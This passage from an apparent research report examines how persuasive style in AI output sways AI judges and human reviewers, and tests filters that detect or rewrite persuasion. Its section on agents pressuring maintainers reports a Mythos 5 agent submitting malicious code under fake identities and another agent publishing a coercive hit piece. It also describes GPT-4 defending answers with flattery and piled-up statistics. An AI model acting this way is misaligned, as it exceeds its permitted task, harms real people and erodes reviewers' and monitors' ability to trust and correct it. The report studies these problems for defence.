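Suppose a judge gives the plain version 6, the paraphrase 6.5 and the overconfident version 7. The result is |1 − 0.5| = 0.5. The plain version's score cancels out, so the index is the average absolute difference between the scores for a styled version and a paraphrase. It doesn't show whether style raised or lowered the score, and a judge whose scores vary randomly would have an index above zero even if it preferred no style.

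A low index is also not enough to make a good judge, because a judge that gave every idea the same score would have a perfect index of zero. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, came close to this. When Ji and colleagues gave it background literature from the idea's field, its index fell to 0.078, but it never scored a better idea above a worse one. They therefore also report how often a judge scores the version with better substance higher, and how often it scores a good idea in plain language above a poor one in persuasive language.

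These are the averages for four general-purpose AI judges:

| Help given to the judge | Style Bias Index | Better substance scored higher | Good plain idea beats poor persuasive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | 50% | 55% |
| Instruction to consider the influence of style | 0.581 | 55% | 57% |
| Notes on style from a general-purpose model | 0.999 | 56% | 85% |
| Notes on style from a specially trained model | 0.501 | 76% | 90% |

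As in the peer-review study, warning the judges about style helped very little. Notes from a general-purpose model, which named the style and warned against rewarding it, stopped the judges from being misled by most of the poor ideas but nearly doubled the index. Ji and colleagues call this over-correction. Presumably the judges began to mark ideas down for showy language, which is equally a bias.

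The specially trained model, SciStyleExtractor, did best overall, but it lowered the index only from 0.566 to 0.501, about 11%. The index fell for the two smaller judges, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, but rose for the two larger ones, from 0.28 to 0.51 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The extractor mainly helped the judges recognise substance. It might do less well with a style of persuasion that isn't in the benchmark, since it works by naming the type of style it has found.

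The index may also exaggerate the original problem because it averages five criteria, including clarity, which ought to depend on how an idea is written. Style affected clarity most, at 1.185. If the five criteria count equally, the other four average about 0.41.

Ji and colleagues did more than Li and colleagues to check that rewriting had preserved the content. Two annotators compared 320 pairs of texts and found the scientific substance intact in 93.1% of them. That share fell from 97.5% for simple paraphrases to 87.5% for the most heavily promotional versions, which combined grand language with claims of novelty and practical value. The rewriting had altered the science in one in eight of those promotional versions, so part of any change in their scores may have been deserved.

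Small changes in score can still matter when a laboratory has time to pursue only a few ideas. Switching all 600 ideas to a different style changed 4.6% of the top five on average and 15.9% of the top 30.

### Removing style from human votes

Evidence about people comes from a different method, which uses statistics instead of rewriting. Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers, ranks models by the users' votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that ran the site introduced *style control*, which estimates how much style affects the votes and adjusts the ranking accordingly. For a vote between models A and B, the formula is:

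logit P(A beats B) = βA − βB + γ · (style difference)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when the two models are equally likely to win. Each β is a model's strength adjusted for style, and γ is the effect of style. Without the last term, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank contestants from pairwise results. For length, the style difference is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, then rescaled to make features comparable. Twenty extra words therefore count for much more between short answers than between long ones. Because the same two models meet many times with answers of varying length, the effect of length can be separated from the strength of the models.

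Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, so the logit is 0.405, and A's answers are always one unit longer on the rescaled measure. With γ = 0.238, length accounts for 0.238 of the logit and the difference in strength accounts for the remaining 0.167. A would win 54% of votes if the answers were equally long. If A's answers were two units longer instead, the difference in strength would be −0.071. A would then win only 48% of votes at equal length, and B would overtake it in the ranking.

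The value 0.238 comes from LMArena's April 2025 update, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Formatting had much smaller effects: 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. Emoji had practically no effect. The effects of tone ranged from −0.043 for mildly negative answers to 0.029 for very positive ones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time in the unadjusted votes, but they may also have been longer or come from better models.

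Adjusting for style can change the ranking a great deal. In the 2024 analysis, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that similarly adjusts for length and formatting, and also for how long an answer takes to load.

Style control corrects the score without changing the text. In the equation from the training experiments, a = q + s, it estimates part of s from many votes and subtracts that estimate from a. This could help a developer choose between models, or stop training from favouring long answers, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has a single cover note to read.

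The correction may also subtract some of q. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that longer answers may be better, for instance when they include step-by-step reasoning. In the billing example, the plain note has 49 words and the selective note has 30, because the plain note describes the two failures. If reviewers preferred the plain note because it describes them, a correction for length would still attribute part of their preference to style. Headings and lists can also make a complicated answer easier to check, so a model should get some credit for using them well.

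A single estimate of γ also doesn't fit every task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena stopped adjusting its default ranking of search assistants for style in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it extended the same formula to two other biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company that had supplied the earlier replies in a conversation. Arena publishes its rankings for text, images, search and documents both with and without style control, which is sensible because nobody knows exactly how much of style's effect is bias.

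### What an experiment on people would need

AI judges may be poor stand-ins for people. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had five AI judges compare answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, with headings, lists and bold text. Four of the five preferred markdown between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people who judged 30 of the same pairs preferred it only 57% of the time on average. With such a small sample, the true figure for people could easily be ten points higher or lower, but it is probably below the figures for those four judges. In the peer-review study, the AI referees' ratings of the original papers correlated only moderately with those of human referees (between 0.40 and 0.62). People could still be more sensitive than AI judges to other features, such as flattery.

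To test whether the results hold for people, researchers would have to give human reviewers the same kind of matched texts. The texts should be about work with a known right answer, such as programs with a full set of tests, so that the researchers could count wrong approvals. A conference paper has no correct score, so the peer-review study shows that AI referees are inconsistent but not whether they overrate bold papers or underrate cautious ones. People would also need to compare the versions claim by claim before the experiment, since automatic checks of citations and code can miss a qualification dropped in the rewording.

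Such an experiment would take hundreds of hours of human reviewing. Li and colleagues collected more than 42,000 AI reviews at about 20 cents each, and the same AI referee could judge every version of a paper afresh. A person who has read the plain note already knows about the two failures when they read the flattering one, so each reviewer can judge only one version of each piece of work. If flattering wording raised wrong approvals from 40% to 50%, researchers would need about 385 verdicts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes per verdict, that is 64 hours of reviewing per version, or about 770 hours for six dimensions in two directions.

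Park and colleagues' experiment on confident wording used a smaller version of this design with human readers, but those readers judged short explanations of moral questions and had no way to run a test. An experiment with programmers would need to give them their usual tools and deadlines, because a compliment in the cover note may have little effect on someone who is about to rerun all 20 tests.

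## Records of real review work

Reviewers at work have their own tools, deadlines and reasons to care about the result, which experiments can only imitate. But nobody randomly assigns these reviewers to plain or persuasive texts, and often nobody finds out later which of their approvals were wrong. It is therefore easier to use records of their work to track changes in review than to identify what caused them.

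### Code reviewers who approve more and comment less

On GitHub, a website that hosts many open-source projects, programmers propose changes to a project by submitting a *pull request*, which is a patch with a description. A reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. AI coding agents, which write and submit code with little supervision, now make pull requests too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people become less strict as they review more pull requests from agents. It covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests.

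In the simplest comparison, which splits each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, or 6.7 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, or 14.5 points. This increase is larger partly because it compares the two extremes, and it may also be less reliable. Half of the reviewers did 17 reviews or fewer, so if the groups are based on the absolute number of earlier reviews, the last group contains only the busiest reviewers, who may always have been more lenient.

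Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22% between the first group and the last, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rate rose the most also tended to cut their comments the most (a correlation of −0.56). The median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that is probably waiting time. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers with a growing backlog began to approve by reflex.

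The main alternative explanation is that the agents improved. Their developers updated them during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. Suppose a reviewer at first approves exactly the 30 good patches in every 100, and later approves 37. At least seven of the later approvals are wrong if the agents still produce only 30 good patches, but all of them could be right if the agents now produce 37.

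Some of the evidence counts against this alternative. For each of 343 reviewers, Yu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted approval from the reviewer's experience and the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers, but with later dates for only 46%. If updates to the agents were responsible, the date should have mattered more. However, a reviewer's experience grows as the months pass, and 17 reviews are very few for separating the two effects. People who reviewed several agents also became more lenient towards Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts (between 8.7 and 9.8 points). This suggests that the reviewers changed rather than any one product, although rival products could have improved over the same months.

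The drop in comments could reflect better code rather than less careful review. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents more would still have inspected the code as closely. Even so, they would have written fewer comments if the code had fewer problems, because comments often point out problems. Better code would also explain why comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most.

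The study's comparison with human-written code has a similar weakness. In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June they approved the agents' about 10 points more often, and the rate for people had fallen to 29.1%. So reviewers had not become more lenient about everything, but the agents may have improved, or developers who had used an agent for months may have learned which tasks to give it.

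Researchers could choose between these explanations by checking how many approved patches later needed repairs or had to be withdrawn. Yu and colleagues recommend showing reviewers their own approval rates alongside data on later defects. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, this kind of feedback helped people resist a model that was always wrong.

The study did not analyse how the agents described their patches, so it is evidence about scrutiny, not persuasion. It is still relevant to what a filter can achieve, because a reviewer who approves by reflex would accept the billing patch with any of the three cover notes, including the plain one that reports both failures.

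### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

A reviewer who is still paying attention can ask the model to justify its answer. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees did this while using GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers, from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick, logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

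When the consultants pushed back, GPT-4 at first produced more statistics to support its original conclusion. If a consultant persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances that it was making an effort. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of tactics, usually without changing its conclusion.

The researchers grouped the tactics under Aristotle's three headings:

- *Ethos*, or appeals to credibility, included displaying calculations, apologising for errors while treating them as minor, and blaming the user for not supplying data.
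- *Logos*, or appeals to logic, included comparisons and precise figures that supported the original answer.
- *Pathos*, or appeals to emotion, included agreeing with the user, copying the user's language and writing "we".

These headings do not separate rational from non-rational persuasion. Showing a calculation counts as an appeal to credibility, though the reviewer may need that calculation to find a mistake. A precise figure counts as an appeal to logic even if there is little evidence for it.

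A filter could delete the apologies and flattery, but it would leave the extra statistics, which may have been the more serious problem. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' own article, warns that large amounts of unrequested data could overwhelm users and convince them to override their expert judgement.

How often this happened is unclear. Walsh quotes one of the researchers as saying that people are persuaded or worn down until they accept the output, but doesn't say how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation. Classifying a model's replies shows which tactics they contain, but estimating the effect of those tactics would require a comparison group whose questions received plain answers. Even the link between pushback and tactics could partly reflect conversation length, since a longer exchange has room for more tactics.

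Accounts of the study also differ on its size. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants. The 72 may be the number who challenged GPT-4's answers.

Downes, who writes about educational technology, also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models may behave differently. He doubts, too, that the investment question had a correct answer. Walsh assumes it had one when he writes that GPT-4 defended its suggestions even when they were wrong. If several brands were reasonable choices, it was not improper for GPT-4 to keep arguing for one of them.

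Ideally, a model would change its answer when an objection is right and keep it when the objection is wrong, since giving way to every objection is sycophancy. Researchers could measure this by having reviewers raise a mix of good and bad objections on questions with known answers.

### Bolder abstracts at a machine learning conference

In the controlled rewriting experiment, AI referees gave higher marks to ICLR submissions that stated their claims more boldly. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) examined how boldly authors write in practice and what they gain from it. They scored the abstracts of 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025.

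An abstract may be bold because the results are strong, so they compared each one with other abstracts that someone could have written about the same work. The procedure had four steps:

1. A model extracted the methods, experiments and results from the paper and left out the surrounding narrative.
2. A model wrote 30 new abstracts from this material, each in the style of a different persona, ranging from very cautious to visionary. They were about as long as the original.
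3. GPT-4o compared the original with each of the 30 and chose the one that made stronger claims.
4. A Bradley–Terry model, the method behind Chatbot Arena's rankings, turned the results into a score.

An abstract that scores one point above a persona should win 73% of comparisons with it. The personas' scores came from 8,700 earlier comparisons between personas. As a check, people with degrees in computer science compared 69 pairs of abstracts, and the majority agreed with GPT-4o on 88.4% of them.

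The score measures how strongly an abstract presents what the paper reports, so it doesn't reflect what the paper leaves out. An abstract that calmly summarizes selectively reported results would still score as modest.

The average boldness score fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. To see whether AI writing tools were involved, Qiu and colleagues used an existing method that uses language patterns to estimate how much of a large collection of text a model wrote. They applied it to 2,000 abstracts from 2024 and 2025, divided into ten groups by score. The estimated share of model-written text was 9.0% in the least bold group and 20.9% in the boldest.

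Two checks suggest that this pattern did not arise because the method mistook bold writing for AI writing. Estimates of AI writing in abstracts from 2017 to 2023 were close to zero, however bold the abstracts were. Among the persona abstracts, all written by a model, the bolder styles did not receive noticeably higher estimates. Qiu and colleagues also found it hard to make a model write cautiously. Two thirds of their personas produced abstracts that were bolder than the papers' original abstracts.

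This is good evidence that models tend to write boldly and that bolder abstracts contain more AI writing. The evidence is weaker for Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that AI tools caused most of the rise. Authors who like bold claims may also be quicker to use AI, and competition for attention has grown, with more than 10,000 submissions in 2025. GPT-4o may also rate prose like its own as bolder. The human check is limited evidence against this, because only 24 of the 69 pairs included an abstract written by a paper's authors.

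Papers with bolder abstracts did not receive better reviews. The correlation between an abstract's boldness score and the paper's average rating was −0.015. Qiu and colleagues find this unsurprising because referees read the whole paper and judge it by its novelty and soundness.

But a correlation of zero could also hide an effect. Suppose that each extra point of boldness in an abstract adds 0.2 points to the paper's rating. Boldness and ratings would still be uncorrelated if papers with abstracts one point bolder were, on average, 0.2 points worse in quality. This would happen if authors of weaker papers compensated with stronger claims. The rewriting experiment avoids the problem by comparing each paper with itself, but its referees were AI models, and the rewriters changed the whole paper rather than just the abstract. The correlation also concerns ratings rather than acceptance. The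 conference's area chairs, who read the reviews and recommend which papers to accept, might respond to bold claims differently.

Bolder papers received more attention outside peer review. Among papers with the same average rating, subfield and year, each extra point of boldness was associated with about 25 more citations and three more mentions in news outlets and blogs. An extra point in the average rating was associated with about 89 more citations. Ratings are an imperfect measure of quality, so some of the boldest papers may have deserved the extra citations. Well-known authors might also write more boldly and attract more readers for reasons other than their boldness.

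Qiu and colleagues suggest that wording matters more to this wider audience because many people read little beyond the abstract. If so, wording would sway a reviewer who relies on a cover note more than a referee who reads the paper.

### Agents that put pressure on maintainers

Maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, decide which changes an open-source project accepts. In 2026, AI agents tried to pressure some maintainers over pull requests.

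AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test of how well models could break into a simulated computer network. The agents had internet access, and the testers had switched off some of the safeguards that developers normally apply. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine out of 43 Mythos 5 runs were involved.

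In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

A student, Sinan Can Demir, had warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which relays a Reuters report, Demir didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent. After the agent replied from two accounts, he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious.

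The evidence of Demir's doubt is one person's recollection, but it shows an agent's messages weakening a correct judgement. A filter that made both accounts sound neutral would still have left him thinking that two people disagreed with him. Testing the code settled the matter because the result did not depend on what anyone said about the code.

The conditions were unusual, and AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. It is also unclear whether the agent thought the people it contacted were real or part of the test.

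Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this question for AISI by recreating the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though apparently to different degrees. Kumari describes a separate analysis in which Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

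Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. A supervisor who reads an agent's reasoning to check its conduct may accept an excuse in it and approve conduct that doesn't deserve approval.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives a first-hand account of another case, which took place outside any test. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires a person who understands the code to be involved in every submission. In February 2026, he closed a pull request from an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun. Willison (2026) describes the proposed change as a minor potential performance improvement.

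The agent responded with a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as facts. Anthropic describes this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. The attempt failed, and the agent later apologised and went on submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh thought that probably no human had told the agent to attack him, but when he wrote his account he didn't know who was running it or what instructions it had.

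Accepting this pull request would not necessarily have been a wrong approval, because Shambaugh objected to how the code reached the project rather than to any fault in it. The blog post threatened his reputation, which made rejecting the code riskier for him, but it did little to make the code look better. A filter that rewrote the agent's pull request would not have changed a post on a public blog.

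Both attempts failed, but that is weak evidence of how often such pressure works. The cases became known because someone noticed them, whereas a maintainer who accepts malicious code from a convincing stranger may not know there is anything to report. Shambaugh believes that a similar attack on someone's reputation would already work against the right person. AISI writes that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

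## Tests of filters that detect or rewrite persuasive language

A good filter would let reviewers depend less on their own vigilance. Researchers have tested how well language models detect and rewrite persuasive text, but mostly on news, encyclopedia entries and online arguments rather than technical work.

### Detecting persuasion

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, tested whether persuasion is harder to detect when a model wrote the text. They began with persuasive texts by people, taken from online news, posts by diplomats and governments on X, and ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds. Four models then produced new texts from each original in four ways:

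- a paraphrase that kept the meaning and the level of persuasion
- a rewrite with the same meaning but subtler persuasion that would be harder to detect
- a rewrite with the same meaning but stronger persuasion
- an open-ended persuasive text based on a one-sentence factual summary of the original

The resulting benchmark, Persuaficial, has about 65,000 short texts in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. The same four models also served as detectors. Without any training or examples, they had to decide whether each text was persuasive. Half the texts in each test were not.

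The researchers scored the detectors with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are persuasive, and recall is the share of persuasive texts that the detector flags. These are the F1 scores for English news:

| Detector | Human text | Paraphrase | Subtle rewrite | Stronger rewrite | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
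| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Across all three English sources, detection scores were about 10% higher for open-ended model texts than for human texts, and about 20% lower for subtle rewrites. The other five languages showed the same pattern. So a model's persuasion is easier to detect than a person's when it is open, but harder when it is subtle.

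None of the English scores for subtle rewrites is higher than 0.67, the F1 that a detector would get by flagging every text (with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1). On ChangeMyView, even the scores for human text were only 0.62 to 0.67.

An F1 score also combines missed persuasion with false alarms. The two can be estimated separately by assuming that each detector was given the same non-persuasive news texts in every test and caught all the open-ended persuasive texts. GPT-4.1 Mini would then have caught 72% of the human texts and 31% of the subtle rewrites, and wrongly flagged 23% of the non-persuasive texts. Gemini 2.0 Flash would have caught 89% and 71%, but wrongly flagged 46%. These figures are upper limits, because the detectors probably missed some open-ended texts. They suggest that Gemini did better on subtle persuasion largely because it flagged texts more readily, whether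 or not they were persuasive.

False alarms matter more when manipulation is rare. If 50 of 1,000 cover notes were subtly manipulative, a detector with Gemini's estimated rates would flag about 35 of them, along with about 440 honest notes. Only 7% of its warnings would be right, so a busy reviewer would soon learn to ignore them.

The benchmark may overstate the danger of subtle persuasion, because nobody measured whether the subtle rewrites still changed readers' minds. Two annotators checked 400 of the English texts and agreed that 88% were persuasive, faithful to the facts and in line with the instructions. But a subtle rewrite can be rated persuasive and still convince fewer people than a more overt version. The detectors were also fairly small models, and larger or newer ones might do better.

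Subtle rewrites softened the language and removed signs that the detectors relied on. A company that rewrites text before screening it could therefore hide persuasion from its own detector, and would do better to screen the original.

Modzelewski and colleagues also compared 196 features of human and AI persuasive writing. The AI texts were less repetitive and used a more varied vocabulary. They had more nouns and other content words, fewer grammatical words, more commas and dashes, and fewer inverted sentences. The stronger rewrites used more comparatives and superlatives, such as "faster" and "best", while the subtle ones used "might" more often and favoured plain statements.

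These differences are of little use for filtering. The comparison covered only persuasive texts, so the differences may reflect general habits of AI writing rather than persuasion, and a reviewer of AI output already knows that a model wrote it. Some of the features are also common in honest technical writing. A programmer who writes that the sign error "might come from the rounding step" uses the word "might" and a plain sentence structure, just as a subtle persuader does.

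### Detecting breaches of Wikipedia's neutrality rules

Wikipedia has a detailed policy on neutral writing, which experienced editors have applied for many years. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used their decisions to test three older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium. The models read passages that editors had changed for lack of neutrality, along with the corrected versions, and labeled each as biased or neutral.

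The models' accuracy ranged from 53% to 63% depending on the model and the instructions, while guessing would give 50%. (The paper's summary gives the best result as 64%.) Including the full text of the policy or ten examples of editors' decisions made no significant difference. The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Without examples, GPT-3.5 called 83% of the passages biased, although only half were, while Mistral-Medium tended to miss bias. A company could therefore change its false alarm rate considerably by switching models.

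The models did best when a passage contained an obviously subjective word, such as "brilliant", but they sometimes flagged a neutral passage because of such a word. In one case, GPT-4 objected that a passage stated an opinion as a fact, when the passage only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. A cover note that quotes a customer calling the old billing function a disaster could trigger the same mistake.

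The low accuracy is partly because the task is difficult. In an earlier study, crowdworkers identified the biased word in a passage only 37% of the time. Each label also reflected one editor's judgment at one time, and another editor might have disagreed. Still, a company that wanted to filter cover notes would probably have neither a policy as detailed as Wikipedia's nor a comparable archive of past decisions.

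### Omission and honest advocacy

A better detector of loaded language would still miss selective omission, because the same words can be honest in one situation and misleading in another. Suppose that two companies receive an identical note:

> Tests 1 to 5 all pass.

The note is a complete report at a company with five tests, but at the company in the billing example, which has 20, it omits two failures. A detector that reads only the note must produce the same result for both companies. If it flags the note, it raises a false alarm at the first company, and if it doesn't, it misses the omission at the second. More training on language can't solve this problem, but access to the test records could.

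Honest advocacy causes the opposite mistake. A colleague who has read the full test results might write:

> Do not release this patch. Customers with large refunds will be charged money that we owe them, and they will be furious.

This note contains an order, a prediction of disaster and an appeal to the reader's fear of angry customers. A detector of rhetorical techniques would correctly flag it as persuasive. It is also good advice, because the patch gets the sign wrong on large refunds. A company that blocked the note would make a wrong approval more likely.

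The Persuaficial benchmark gives a detector the same credit for flagging a sound argument as for flagging propaganda, and it doesn't measure what a text has left out. A high score would therefore show that a system can detect persuasion, but not that it can distinguish the persuasion a reviewer should resist from the rest.

A detector does less harm if it only warns the reviewer, who can still read the colleague's advice. Rewriting is harder because the reviewer may never see what the filter removed.

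### Two scores for a rewriter

A rewriter has to remove persuasion and preserve content. Let P be a measure of how persuasive a text is. If x is the original and y is the rewritten version, the two scores are:

persuasion removed = P(x) − P(y)

content preserved = (claims, numbers and qualifications in x that y still contains) / (all those in x)

Either score is easy to maximise if the other is ignored. A rewriter can preserve all the content by copying the original, or remove all the persuasion by returning a blank page. Between these extremes, the scores conflict whenever a phrase both conveys content and persuades, as a hedge such as "probably" can.

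Researchers usually measure persuasion, or a related quality such as bias or rudeness, with a classifier or human ratings. For this report, a better measure would be how often reviewers wrongly approve the work after reading the original text, compared with the filtered text.

For content, the most accurate method is to list the original's claims and check for each one, but this is slow. A common substitute is BERTScore, which uses a language model to match each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, then averages the similarities. It handles synonyms well but can miss small changes that reverse the meaning:

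> The patch passes 18 of 20 tests.

> The patch fails 18 of 20 tests.

These sentences share nearly every word, so they should receive a high similarity score, even though one describes a nearly finished patch and the other a disaster.

The formula for content is also incomplete, because it counts the claims the rewriter lost but not the ones it added. A rewriter that kept every claim and invented three more would get a perfect score, so a fair test has to count additions separately.

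### Rewriting by Wikipedia's rules

Ashkinaze and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased passages and compared the words it removed with those Wikipedia's editors had removed. Across all the instructions they tried, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words the editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed.

The result depended on the instructions. In some versions, GPT-4 first wrote a critique of the passage, and in some the researchers told it to make only necessary changes:

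| Instructions | Editors' removals that GPT-4 also made | GPT-4's removals that editors also made |
|---|---|---|
| Critique first, no limit on changes | 89% | 29% |
| Critique first, necessary changes only | 82% | 36% |
| Rewrite directly, no limit on changes | 77% | 37% |
| Rewrite directly, necessary changes only | 67% | 47% |

Every step that made GPT-4 more selective also made it miss more of the words that editors objected to. This is only an indirect sign of lost content, because a change can be harmless even if editors didn't make it.

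Editors removed an average of 2.4 words and added 1.4, while GPT-4 removed 5.8 and added 8.0. Ashkinaze and colleagues did a small check and concluded that GPT-4 was adding unnecessary words rather than new facts.

Some examples are more worrying for a reviewer. One passage said that, unfortunately, people in Java rarely use a certain language, especially because they think it is out of date. The editor deleted only "Unfortunately". One of GPT-4's versions changed "especially because" to "possibly because", which made the explanation less certain. Another replaced the explanation with a vague reference to changing linguistic preferences.

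In another example, the original wording was that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" various conditions. GPT-4 changed this to "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in the other. The editor had written "treats", so Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have followed the neutrality policy better than the editor did. That view is reasonable for an encyclopedia, but in a research report "claims to treat" would cast doubt on a finding that might be well supported, and "provides services" would delete it.

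GPT-4 also sometimes added promotional language. After the editor removed the word "noted" from a description of a photographer, one of GPT-4's versions called him widely recognised for his contributions to photography.

The researchers then showed the rewrites to 147 crowdworkers, who didn't know which came from GPT-4. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's version as the more neutral 70% of the time and as the more fluent 61% of the time. They also judged that about 40% of the rewrites had removed more information than neutrality required, whether GPT-4 or an editor had written them.

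The preference for fluent rewrites is a drawback in a filter for reviewers, because people tend to find fluent text more believable. A rewriter that removes a compliment and smooths the prose may replace one reason for misplaced trust with another. The experiment did not measure belief, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### A rewriter trained on both scores

An older experiment built the two scores into training. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, wanted to make hostile or excessively emotional arguments from online forums fit for a civil debate. They started with a small Llama model and rewarded it for each rewrite as follows:

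reward = w × similarity + (1 − w) × appropriateness

BERTScore measured how similar each rewrite was to the original argument, and a classifier trained on human judgements scored its appropriateness. The weight w set how much each score counted. A separate penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The researchers also hired five people to rewrite the same 225 test arguments by hand.

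Other people then rated how well each version kept the original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared pairs of versions for overall quality and appropriateness. The researchers turned these comparisons into a ranking of the six versions of each argument, where 1 is best:

| Rewriter | Arguments made appropriate, according to the classifier | Similarity | Meaning kept (1–5) | Average rank |
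|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on appropriateness only | 96% | 0.25 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| Trained mostly on appropriateness | 93% | 0.36 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| Trained on both equally | 83% | 0.47 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| Trained mostly on similarity | 37% | 0.81 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| Llama before this training | 62% | 0.62 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| Human writers | 77% | 0.39 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

Almost every argument became appropriate when the reward ignored similarity to the original, but the rewrites lost much of the original meaning. When similarity counted most, the rewrites kept the meaning but also most of the hostility. The human writers changed a lot of content too, which suggests that part of the problem lies in the task, since removing the insult from an argument that is mainly an insult leaves little behind.

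BERTScore, a similarity score, is an imperfect measure of whether a rewrite keeps the meaning. The human writers' rewrites scored lower on it than those of the model trained on both goals equally, but people rated the human rewrites slightly better at keeping the meaning.

The least faithful rewriter had the best average rank. It came first for 45% of the arguments, while the most faithful one came last for 52%. People were asked to judge appropriateness, among other things, so the ranking favoured appropriate rewrites by design. Even so, a company that chose its filter by asking readers which version they liked best could end up with the one that loses the most content. Training a filter on readers' approval would be riskier still, because training on approval is also what makes the original model persuasive.

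In rare cases, the rewriter trained only on appropriateness reversed or neutralised an author's position, sometimes by changing "not" to "is" or by adding counterarguments. A rewriter that reversed a statement in a cover note could change "test 14 does not pass" to "test 14 passes" while making the note more polite.

Current models are much more capable than the one in this experiment and should do better on both scores at once, though words that both persuade and inform would still be a problem.

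### Slants that rewriters add

A rewriter can also introduce its own framing. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The classification changed for 14.5% to 34.5% of the product reviews and 21.9% to 26.2% of the interviews, depending on which model wrote the summary.

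Most of the changes in the product reviews were from positive to neutral. This is roughly what one would expect from a neutral rewriter, but a product review is partly meant to convey the customer's enthusiasm. Among the interviews, 7% to 9% went from neutral to negative, and 9% to 13% went from negative to neutral.

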